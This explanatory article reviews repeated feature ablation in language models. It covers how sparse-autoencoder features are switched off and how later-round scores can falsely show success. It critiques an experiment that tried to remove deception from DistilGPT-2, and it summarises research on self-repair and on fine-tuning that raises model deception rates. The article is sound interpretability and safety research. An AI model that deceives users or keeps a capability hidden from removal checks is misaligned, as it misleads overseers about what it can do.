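# Repeated feature ablation: how function returns to removed components, and how to score later rounds

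## Features, ablation and the scores used to judge removal

Repeated feature ablation is a method for trying to remove a behaviour from a neural network in stages. In each round, researchers search the network's internal activity for the features that carry the behaviour, switch those features off, retrain the network to see whether the behaviour comes back, and measure what is left. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It interests people in AI safety because they would like to remove capacities such as deception from a model without changing the rest of it.

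Later rounds are harder to score because retraining can return the behaviour to features that were switched off earlier. If this happens by the fifth round, a score that covers only the features not switched off in the first four goes down, which looks like success, even though the network behaves as it did before. One remedy is to hold every previously removed feature at zero during scoring. Another is to score the network as it runs, with no features held at zero. The choice depends on the details of what "switching off" a feature means.

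### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. The list at one layer and one token is an activation vector. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. That output comes from attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

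A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a plural subject or a false statement. Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. The usual formula, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is f(x) = σ(Wx + c), where W and c are learned numbers and σ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Its decoder holds one vector per feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the whole decomposition as

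x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is that feature's decoder vector and b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features do not reproduce.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and gave them 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. The error still made up 1–15% of the variance in x, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

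### Four ways to switch a feature off

Ablation means switching off a component, by setting it to zero or another fixed value, to see what changes. The gentlest version for an SAE feature sets its activation to zero and keeps everything else, reconstruction error included, so that the network carries on from

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ

Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to subjects by ablating only a few features, leaving all the errors in place. Ablation doesn't change the network's weights. Instead, a piece of code intercepts the activation vector during the run and subtracts the feature. The feature contributes nothing while that code is active, in training as well as in testing, and returns as soon as the code is removed.

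An ablation of this kind can hold up under further training. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from a biography, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then zeroed 55 features that looked irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy when scored on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. After the ablated classifier was fine-tuned on the same skewed data, its accuracy was 93.1% for profession and 52.0% for gender, so the gender signal did not return.

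Researchers can instead zero the feature's decoder vector vᵢ, as Kapelko did in *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), an attempt to remove deception from a small language model over ten rounds. This edits the SAE and not the network, so it has an effect only if the SAE's output replaces the original activation vector. Researchers must either compute the error with the intact decoder or leave it out, because an error computed with the edited decoder includes the missing term fᵢ(x)vᵢ, and adding it back restores the feature in full. The edit lasts through later training if the SAE stays in place and its decoder is frozen. If the decoder is trainable, the gradient on the zeroed vector is fᵢ(x) times the gradient at the SAE's output, so the vector starts to grow back whenever the feature is active. The edit doesn't change the encoder, so the feature's activation can still be large even when the feature adds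 nothing to the SAE's output.

Zeroing weights changes the saved model, but further training can undo the change. For a weight w that multiplies an input u, the gradient is u times the gradient at the output. This does not depend directly on w, so a zero weight can change like any other. Keeping it at zero during training requires a mask, a rule that holds chosen components at zero whenever the network runs. The exception is a unit whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. With ReLU and similar activation functions, each of their gradients then contains a zero factor, so the unit stays dead.

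The fourth method projects out a direction. For a direction ŵ of length one, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the formula

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where h is the activation vector. This removes everything along ŵ, including whatever other features and the reconstruction error happen to contribute there. Zeroing a feature's activation removes only that feature's own share. (Kapelko describes zeroing the decoder vector as making the output orthogonal to the feature. That holds only if nothing else in the reconstruction overlaps with it.)

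*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes whether the effect of a projection lasts in a two-layer linear model that keeps training with the projection fixed. No gradient reaches the removed direction, so the weights that wrote the unwanted concept there stay unchanged and would write it again if someone lifted the projection. Training also immediately starts to write the concept into the remaining directions. In a network with a residual stream, layers after the projection can add to the removed direction again, so keeping that direction clear would require projecting at every later layer.

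### The value that replaces a component

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that for many components there is no good reason to think "off" means zero, and lists alternatives to zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's value on a different input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value affects the result. Replacing a component's value deletes the information it carried about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then receive a value that fits some other input, or one that never occurred in training, and this makes the output wrong. Their own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant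 that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences where the model has to pick the right one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

An older result shows that the mean is not always safer than zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that clamping parts of an image classifier to their average did more damage than clamping them to zero, and they used zero from then on. This may be because their networks used ReLU units, which often output exactly zero in normal operation.

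Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same component. A 2026 experiment tested both on an attention head in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and measured a layer-12 SAE feature that fires on the second occurrence of a repeated token. Zeroing the head cut the feature's activation by 57%, while setting the head to its average output raised it by 7%. The head therefore appears to drive the feature only under zero ablation. These effect sizes come from a single run on one model and one layer, so they may not carry over. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that a head's output consists of an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so the 57% drop probably came from losing the average part.

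Zero and mean ablation often agree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated grammar-related units in seven language models and correlated the accuracy losses under the two methods. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in five models, where average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that zeroing the five most important heads of Llama-3.1-8B and setting them to their averages caused similar losses on maths problems.

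Zero ablation suits SAE features better than attention heads, because a sparse feature is already zero on most inputs and later layers often receive that value. But later layers do not normally receive a zero on inputs where the feature should fire, and tests of the behaviour use those inputs.

### Feature activity and behaviour

Researchers can score what is left of a behaviour by how strongly its features fire, for example on deceptive text compared with truthful text. Kapelko's score works this way. They can instead test the model's output by asking for a false answer and counting how often it gives one. The activation score is easy to compute, so it is tempting to use it in place of the behavioural test, which measures what people care about.

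The evidence for doing so is poor. Morcos and colleagues compared how selectively a unit responded to one class of image with how much damage its ablation did. In a simple digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly reports that, in language models, features whose activations match a concept well are relatively ineffective at pushing the output towards that concept. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour already known to accompany it.

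Behaviour can also return while the features are still suppressed. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) cites work in which researchers recovered a suppressed behaviour by editing the residual stream while holding the targeted SAE features fixed.

Jiang found the same gap with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activation vectors. In small models that track the nesting depth of brackets, projecting out the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe fitted afterwards could read the depth as well as before. As a toy example, suppose a network stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the first probe uses the first copy. Projecting out that copy leaves (0, y), so the first probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second copy. Whether task accuracy falls depends on which copy the later layers use, which can't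 be determined from either probe.

A third number usually accompanies these, to show what the ablation has done to the model in general. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts ordinary text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the model gave to the k-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In Kapelko's experiment it rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over ten rounds, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 2.4% to 1.8%. Perplexity on general text says almost nothing about whether the target behaviour is still there. Its use is to catch the case where the behaviour went away because the whole model got worse.

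### Live, masked and remaining-feature scores

Let N be the network at the moment of scoring, after any retraining, and let A be the set of earlier removals, meaning all components that researchers ablated in rounds before the one they are scoring. Write N∖A for the same network with the same weights, running under a mask that holds everything in A at zero. S is some measure of the capability, and cᵢ(N) is the contribution of feature i when N runs without the mask. Then

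live score = S(N)

masked score = S(N∖A)

remaining-feature score = Σ cᵢ(N), over all features i not in A

The masked score comes from a different run of the network, while the remaining-feature score comes from the same run as the live score but leaves some terms out of the sum.

Suppose three features, a, b and c, contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a behaviour, and the capability is the sum of these contributions. Researchers ablate a in the first round. Recovery training, which lets the network regain the lost function, then brings a's contribution back to 6. At the next scoring, A contains only a. The live score is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. The remaining-feature score is 3 + 1 = 4. The masked score is also 4 if the contributions of b and c stay the same when a is set to zero.

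Removing component a may change how the others behave. Other components sometimes compensate within a single run, without retraining, which researchers call self-repair. Equally, component b may take its input from a and weaken without it.

| What happens to b when the mask holds a at zero | Live | Masked | Remaining-feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| b stays at 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| b rises to 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
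| b falls to 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

All three scores were 10 before the first round, because A was empty. A researcher who tracked only the remaining-feature score would see it drop from 10 to 4 and might conclude that the network had lost more than half of the behaviour, although it still has all of it.

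## The experiment in which the misleading score was reported

The only direct report of a score going wrong in this way is Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation*, a short paper from September 2025. Kapelko wanted to test two views of how a network stores a complex behaviour. The first is that a small, identifiable set of features carries the behaviour, so researchers can remove those features and leave the rest of the model intact. The second is that the behaviour depends on many components that also have other functions, so removing some of them would damage the model in general, and other components could take over the lost function.

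### The model and the data

The experiment used DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. It is a lighter version of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million, according to Hugging Face's model card, *DistilGPT2*. Kapelko defined deception as the ability to deliberately give a factually wrong answer when a prompt asks for a false statement, and used GPT-4 to write 1,000 truthful statements and 1,000 deceptive ones.

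DistilGPT-2 probably can't do anything like this deliberately. Its model card repeats a warning from OpenAI that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so the experiment is probably better understood as being about false statements than about lying. A feature could also separate the two datasets because they differ in style or subject matter. Kapelko lists the dataset as a possible source of bias.

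Kapelko first tried to train SAEs on the entire residual stream, but perplexity rose catastrophically. Some rise is normal when an SAE's output replaces the original activations in a small model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), which Kapelko cites for the SAE method, reports that perplexity rose from 25 to 40 after this replacement at one layer of Pythia-70M. Kapelko then switched to the MLP activations in layers 2 and 3, hypothesizing that concepts form there. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP activations, they found many features that were easier to interpret than single neurons, but many others never fired.

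The SAEs also had very little training data, because Kapelko trained them on activations from the 2,000 statements. Even if each statement had 100 tokens, which is long, this would give 200,000 different activation vectors per layer. Cunningham and colleagues used between 5 and 50 million, and current practice is hundreds of millions or more, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

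### One cycle

Kapelko began each cycle by running the current model on both datasets, recording how strongly each SAE feature fired, and scoring each feature for its link to deception. The highest-scoring features were the candidates for ablation, which meant zeroing their weights in the SAE's decoder. Kapelko ablated up to 50 features per cycle, varying the number to keep the resulting rise in perplexity on validation text below a fixed limit. The value of that limit is not in the paper.

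The next step was recovery training, which Kapelko calls a stress test. The model trained on only the deceptive statements for five epochs, or passes through the data. Kapelko then measured the score and the perplexity again before starting the next cycle. Ten cycles could remove up to 500 features, and over those cycles the model trained on the same 1,000 deceptive statements 50 times.

### The score

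The formula for the score of a feature f, which Kapelko calls the Deception Score, is

score(f) = (maximum activation of f on deceptive text) / (mean activation of f on truthful text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kapelko describes the score as a measure of how much more frequently the feature fires on deceptive examples, but the formula doesn't count how often anything fires. It divides a maximum on one dataset by a mean on the other. A maximum is usually well above a mean, so the score can be high even when a feature behaves the same way on both datasets.

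Suppose a feature is rarely active, with a mean activation of 0.1 and a maximum of 5 on both truthful and deceptive text. Its score is 5/0.1, or about 50, although its activation does not help identify which dataset a statement came from. A second feature is active most of the time, with a mean of 2 on truthful text, and a mean of 4 and a maximum of 6 on deceptive text. It is twice as active on deceptive text on average, yet its score is only 6/2 = 3. Kapelko's procedure would ablate the uninformative feature first.

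The problem is worst for features that never fire on truthful text. Their mean there is zero, so the formula divides by ε alone. With ε at one millionth, a feature that reached an activation of 0.5 on a single token of a single deceptive statement would score 500,000. SAE features are sparse by design, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their activations as heavy-tailed, meaning that occasional values are very large. The top 50 could therefore consist largely of features that rarely fire, whether or not they had much to do with deception.

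Other researchers have used formulas that avoid this. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to find the features behind dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. The first is the number of tokens on which a feature fires in the target text minus the number in harmless text. The second is the feature's total activation on the target text divided by its total on the harmless text. If the two datasets are the same size, the rare feature that behaves identically on both gets a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, so neither measure would pick it out.

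Kapelko also reports no test of deceptive behaviour, so all the paper's claims about deceptive capability are based on activations, which are a poor guide to what a model does.

### Results over ten cycles

In each of the ten cycles, the score fell sharply after ablation and recovered during the training that followed. By the start of the next cycle it was back at its original level, and often above it. Kapelko measured perplexity on the WikiText benchmark, which rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, an average of 1.5 points per cycle. Most of the rise happened during training.

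Kapelko concluded that deception in DistilGPT-2 is redundant and distributed, that the model shifts to other pathways when some are removed, and that recovering the function caused the rise in perplexity. The results fit this account, but each also has a simpler explanation.

The sharp fall in the score after each ablation may result from how the score was calculated. An ablated feature still has its encoder, so it keeps its own score on the same activations unless the calculation excludes it. If Kapelko excluded the features that had just been ablated, the overall score would almost certainly have fallen even if none of them had any connection with deception, because they had the highest scores. Some of the fall could still be a real effect of the ablation, since changing the output of layer 2 changes the input to layer 3.

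The timing of the perplexity rise is also less informative than it looks. Kapelko limited how much perplexity could rise at the ablation step, so any large increase had to happen during training.

### The misleading score and the correction

Kapelko reports that the score "became meaningless" if it ignored features ablated in earlier cycles. According to Kapelko, training could move the function onto these supposedly removed features instead of onto new ones, which made the score misleadingly low. Kapelko corrected this by setting the activations of all previously ablated features to zero when calculating the current cycle's score.

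Kapelko doesn't report the score with or without the correction, the activations of the old features, or the cycle in which the problem appeared. Readers therefore can't tell whether the score was 5% or 95% too low, or how Kapelko established that the function had moved onto old features.

If the old features had become more active on deceptive text, an uncorrected score that included them would normally have gone up. For the score to be too low under this explanation, it must have left them out, which would make it a remaining-feature score. But setting the old features' recorded activations to zero would not change such a score.

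### Can the correction work?

The scores depend on what Kapelko means by zeroing an activation. The simplest reading is that the model runs as usual, the SAE records how strongly each feature fires, and the researcher then replaces the old features' values with zeros. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, the encoder calculates each feature's value using only the activation vector and that feature's own weights, then applies ReLU. Replacing one recorded value with zero therefore doesn't change the others. The old feature's score becomes 0/(0 + ε) = 0, and every other feature keeps its score.

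No score can be negative, because ReLU never produces a negative activation. Setting some scores to zero therefore can't raise their sum, average or maximum. Dropping the old features from an average altogether could raise it only if they scored below the average, and features that had taken over the function should score above it. So if Kapelko scored the features separately, zeroing the recorded activations could not have corrected a score that was too low.

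Setting the old features to zero could have raised the score if Kapelko pooled the activations before dividing. In a simple version, the score is the total activation on deceptive text divided by the total on truthful text. Suppose the old features contribute 4 to the deceptive total and 8 to the truthful total, while the other features contribute 6 and 2. The pooled ratio is (4 + 6)/(8 + 2) = 1. With the old features at zero, it rises to 6/2 = 3, even though the other features have not changed.

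This rise has nothing to do with deception returning to the old features. In the example, they are more active on truthful text, and taking them out removes more from the bottom of the fraction than from the top. If the function really had moved onto them, they should respond more to deceptive text, and zeroing them would push the ratio down. Exchanging the two groups' numbers shows this:

| Old features respond more to | Old features (deceptive, truthful) | Other features (deceptive, truthful) | Ratio before zeroing | Ratio after zeroing |
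|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful text | 4, 8 | 6, 2 | 10/10 = 1 | 6/2 = 3 |
| Deceptive text | 6, 2 | 4, 8 | 10/10 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

If the old features contribute a to the numerator and b to the denominator, and the others contribute c and d, zeroing the old features changes the ratio from (a + c)/(b + d) to c/d. The ratio rises only when a/b is smaller than c/d, that is, when the old features are less specific to deception than the rest. A pooled score could therefore go up after the correction for the opposite reason to the one Kapelko gives.

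Another reading is that Kapelko reran the network with the old features held at zero, which would give a masked score. On the same text, this can change only features that come later in the network, so holding a layer 2 feature at zero can affect layer 3, but layer 3 can't affect layer 2. The layer 3 features might compensate or weaken, like feature b in the earlier example, so a rerun could raise or lower the score.

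Kapelko describes zeroing the old features only as a change to how the score is calculated. But the correction makes most sense if those features also stayed at zero during training, because function could not then return to them and any recovery would have to use features that the score covers.

### Details missing from the paper

Four missing details would settle most of these questions.

- How did Kapelko combine the feature scores? The formula gives one score per feature, while the graph of results shows a single score for the whole model at each point. That number might be an average over all features, an average over the top 50, a maximum or a pooled ratio. As the examples above show, the correction affects these differently.

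- Did Kapelko refit the SAEs? In an early version of the experiment, Kapelko blocked the feature numbers identified in the first cycle throughout, and perplexity rose to 120 after the first round of training. Kapelko concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations so much that the old dictionary was no longer valid. This suggests that later versions refitted the SAEs in each cycle, but the paper doesn't state it.

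- Did the old ablations stay in force during training? If they did, old features could become very active on deceptive text without having any effect on the model. Kapelko may have seen activity of this kind and taken it for the return of the function. If the ablations lapsed during training, the return may have been real.

- How did Kapelko recognise old features in later cycles? The correction needs a list of them, but a list of feature numbers is of little use once the dictionary has become invalid. In a refitted SAE, feature 17 need not have anything to do with the old feature 17.

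Matching features by their directions instead of their numbers would also be hard with so little data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of an unchanged model, Gemma-2-2B, with different amounts of text. Only 2% of the features from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% from one trained on 50 million, had a strict match in an SAE trained on 500 million. Kapelko's SAEs were probably trained on far fewer than 5 million tokens, and the model was changing between cycles.

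The missing information about refitting also makes the perplexity figures harder to interpret. If an SAE fitted to the original model stayed in place while the model trained, it would reconstruct the new activations less and less accurately. That could explain some of the jump to 120 in the early version, and perhaps some of the slower rise over ten cycles, without any loss of language ability in the model's own weights.

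### What the training did by itself

Kapelko did not test removing randomly chosen features instead of the high-scoring ones, and acknowledges that doing so would strengthen the evidence. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*. They zeroed at most 0.5% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chosen because they mattered for code but not for general text, and the model's success rate on programming problems fell from 62.8% to zero. When they instead zeroed the same number of other parameters with similar magnitudes, the success rate was still 59.8%. Without such a comparison, there is no way to know whether Kapelko's chosen features had any special role in deception.

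A second missing comparison, training on the deceptive statements without any ablation, is probably more important. The recovery phase trains the model directly on the behaviour it is supposed to have lost. A rising score during this phase could mean that the model has rebuilt a damaged function, but it could equally mean that the model is learning to produce false statements from the training examples. The score often ended up above its original level, which fits the second explanation at least as well.

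Training on false material can make a model more deceptive even when the material is about something else. Hu, Wang and colleagues (*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical answers without ablating anything. Its deception rate on a standard benchmark was 26.94% before fine-tuning, 22.16% after training on correct answers and 34.46% after training on severely incorrect ones. The effect was much weaker for code, with a rate of 26.79% after training on badly insecure code and 24.67% after training on normal code. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is far larger than DistilGPT-2, and the benchmark compares a model's answers with what it appears to believe, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But Kapelko's training was much more direct, because the statements were examples of the behaviour under study.

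The rise in perplexity has a similar explanation. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts usually makes a model worse at predicting other text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), using models with 15 to 90 million parameters, a range that includes DistilGPT-2. When they fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter model on tasks such as maths, code and question answering, its perplexity on general web text rose, and the rise was larger at higher learning rates. Kapelko doesn't report a learning rate.

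Kapelko mentions catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, but treats it as part of the harm done by recovering from ablation. Forgetting also happens without ablation. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an intact 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, and it got worse at predicting the general text it had originally learned from. They also found that smaller models forget more, because they have less spare capacity, and that penalising changes to the model's predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated forgetting. Kapelko trained an 82-million-parameter model for fifty passes through 1,000 false statements and reported no safeguard of this kind, so this training alone could plausibly account for much of the rise in perplexity.

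## The case for holding earlier removals at zero

Kapelko's correction has a good argument behind it, even though the paper lacks the detail to show whether it worked. Suppose researchers ablated a set of features, A, in earlier rounds and ablate another set, B, in the current round. They want to claim that the behaviour depends on A and B together, so that removing both removes it. Only a run with both sets off tests that claim. If retraining has brought A back, a run without a mask tests the removal of B alone, which can fail even when the original claim is true. (If the earlier ablations are still in force, the mask changes nothing and the live and masked scores are the same.)

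### When contributions don't add up

The two scores can come apart completely. Suppose the capability is

y = min(10, old + remaining)

where "old" is the total contribution of the earlier removals, "remaining" is the contribution of the features not yet removed, and 10 is a ceiling, such as full marks on a test. After retraining, old = 10 and remaining = 8. The researchers now ablate the remaining features.

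| | Before ablating the remaining features | After | Cost of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old features running | min(10, 18) = 10 | min(10, 10) = 10 | 0 |
| Old features at zero | min(10, 8) = 8 | min(10, 0) = 0 | 8 |

The remaining features can produce 80% of the behaviour by themselves, but a researcher going by the live score would conclude that they have nothing to do with it. If the researcher ruled them out and then found a permanent way to remove the old features, the network would still score 8.

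The mask is necessary because the score has a ceiling. Without one, as in the earlier example where features contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a simple sum, ablating the second feature lowers the score by 3 whether or not the first is running. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an ADDER gate. In an OR gate, any one of several inputs is enough, and in an AND gate all of them are necessary. Most methods for finding a circuit, the set of components that performs a task, start from the normal run and replace components to see what breaks. Chen and colleagues prove that this approach can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. They also found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. The saturating example is close to an OR gate because either group of features alone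 brings the score to at least 8.

AND gates cause the opposite problem. If y = min(old, remaining), with the same values as before, the live score starts at 8 and ablating the remaining features reduces it to 0. With the old features held at zero, the score is already 0, so the same ablation has no effect. The masked score correctly shows that the remaining features can't produce the behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that they are essential to the network as it currently runs.

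### Self-repair

Self-repair shows that real language models contain backups. In an early case, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads in GPT-2-small that normally supply a name, and other heads began to supply it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer. They measured these contributions in logits, the raw scores a model turns into probabilities.

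In the examples shown, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed ablation. Wang's group had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

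McGrath and colleagues found the effect while trying to automate repeated ablation, and warned that it causes problems there. A procedure that ranks components by how much damage ablating them does will rank a component too low if other components compensate for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when only a single attention head is missing. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, in several model families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens from its own training data. Their measure compares the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

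self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms, neither of which involves a spare component taking over.

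The first mechanism that compensates for a removed head is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this offset around 30% of its direct effect on average, though the figure is only a rough guide. The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons repaired at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases.

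The LayerNorm result is a reason for caution with masks. In one head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the scaling factor on every token tested, while replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank it on about 91% of tokens. A mask that holds many features at zero could therefore inflate the contributions of the remaining features and raise the masked score. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the LayerNorm factor during the test or avoiding zero ablation.

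### Conditional co-ablation

The existing method closest to the masked score is a July 2026 method for finding backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how ablating a component affects a model, once with a chosen "primary" set running and once with that set ablated. Ablating a backup should have a larger effect when the primary set is also ablated. In repeated feature ablation, the earlier removals would be the primary set.

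Their main test uses the task on which Wang's group discovered backup heads. GPT-2-small reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the margin between the logits for the right name and the wrong one. Three primary heads supply the name, and Wang's group had documented eight backups. Gong and colleagues report an intact margin of 2.57. Ablating the primaries costs 0.28, ablating the backups costs 0.30, and ablating both costs 1.30, which gives the same kind of table as the saturating example:

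| | Backups running | Backups ablated | Cost of ablating the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries running | 2.57 | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Primaries ablated | 2.29 | 1.27 | 1.02 |

The backups matter more than three times as much once the primaries are ablated, so a test that left the primaries running would have missed most of the backups' importance. About half of the margin remains with all eleven heads ablated, so other components must contribute too.

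#### How the score works

Let z₀ be the model's logits in a normal run, z_u the logits with component u ablated, z_S the logits with the primary set S ablated, and z_(S+u) the logits with both ablated. The two effects of ablating u are

with S running: d_u = z₀ − z_u

with S ablated: d_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S+u)

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E(d_(u|S)) − E(d_u)

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, averaged over inputs. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so E is rightly zero for such a change.

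Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be necessary. They construct a model with a backup and an irrelevant component. While the primary set runs, the two have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either has no effect, so any score based on those measurements is the same for both. Once the primary set is ablated, removing the backup changes the output, but removing the irrelevant component still does not. The remaining features in the saturating example are like the backup. While the old features run, neither ablating the remaining ones nor changing them slightly affects the output, because the total is far above the ceiling.

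Their second result explains what the growth consists of. The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone. In the saturating example, ablating everything costs 10, ablating the old features alone costs 2 and ablating the remaining ones alone costs 0, so the interaction is 10 − 2 − 0 = 8. This is exactly how much the cost of ablating the remaining features grew under the mask. With more components there are also interactions among three, four or more at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that

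d_(u|S) − d_u = the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S

Three primary heads give seven such terms: three that link u to one head, three that link it to two, and one that links it to all three. For k old features there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms, so measuring them separately soon becomes impractical, but the two-state comparison gives their exact total in a few runs. Because positive and negative terms cancel, the total can be small even when individual terms are large.

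Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, reach a similar conclusion from causal statistics. They show that the measured effect of a single component already includes its interactions with the rest of the model, and that negative interactions make the backup heads in GPT-2-small look unimportant. They also found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7. Adding components to a mask can therefore raise a score, so an increase in the masked score between rounds doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour has come back.

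#### How well it found the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 non-primary heads in GPT-2-small and checked whether the eight documented backups were at the top. They report the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation with the primaries running | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate with the primaries running | 0.665 |
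| Effect of ablation with the primaries off | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The third row matters for anyone who plans to use a masked score by itself. Measuring only with the primaries off mixes components that matter in either state with those that matter more because the primaries are gone. Subtracting one state's score from the other's separates the two groups. The same subtraction raised the gradient-based method's result from 0.665 to 0.938. Even so, conditional co-ablation ranked only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight.

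Researchers can also find likely backups from the normal run by comparing heads with each other. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the primaries scored 0.93, almost as high as conditional co-ablation. But its top heads were a poorer substitute for the documented backups. When the researchers ablated the primaries along with each method's top eight heads, the margin differed from the one they got by ablating the primaries and the documented backups by an average of 1.79 for this ranking and 0.99 for conditional co-ablation.

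The result depended on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the real primaries in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Ablating these instead gave about 0.40, worse than chance. Adding one unrelated head to the real set gave 0.92, and adding four gave 0.74. This weakens the case for a mask built from Kapelko's removals, because many of them may have had no connection with deception.

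They also tested whether the backups' response kept the margin up. After ablating the primaries, they held the backup heads at their outputs from the normal run so that they couldn't respond, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. LayerNorm doesn't explain the ranking, because the ranking improved to 0.983 when they froze the scaling factor.

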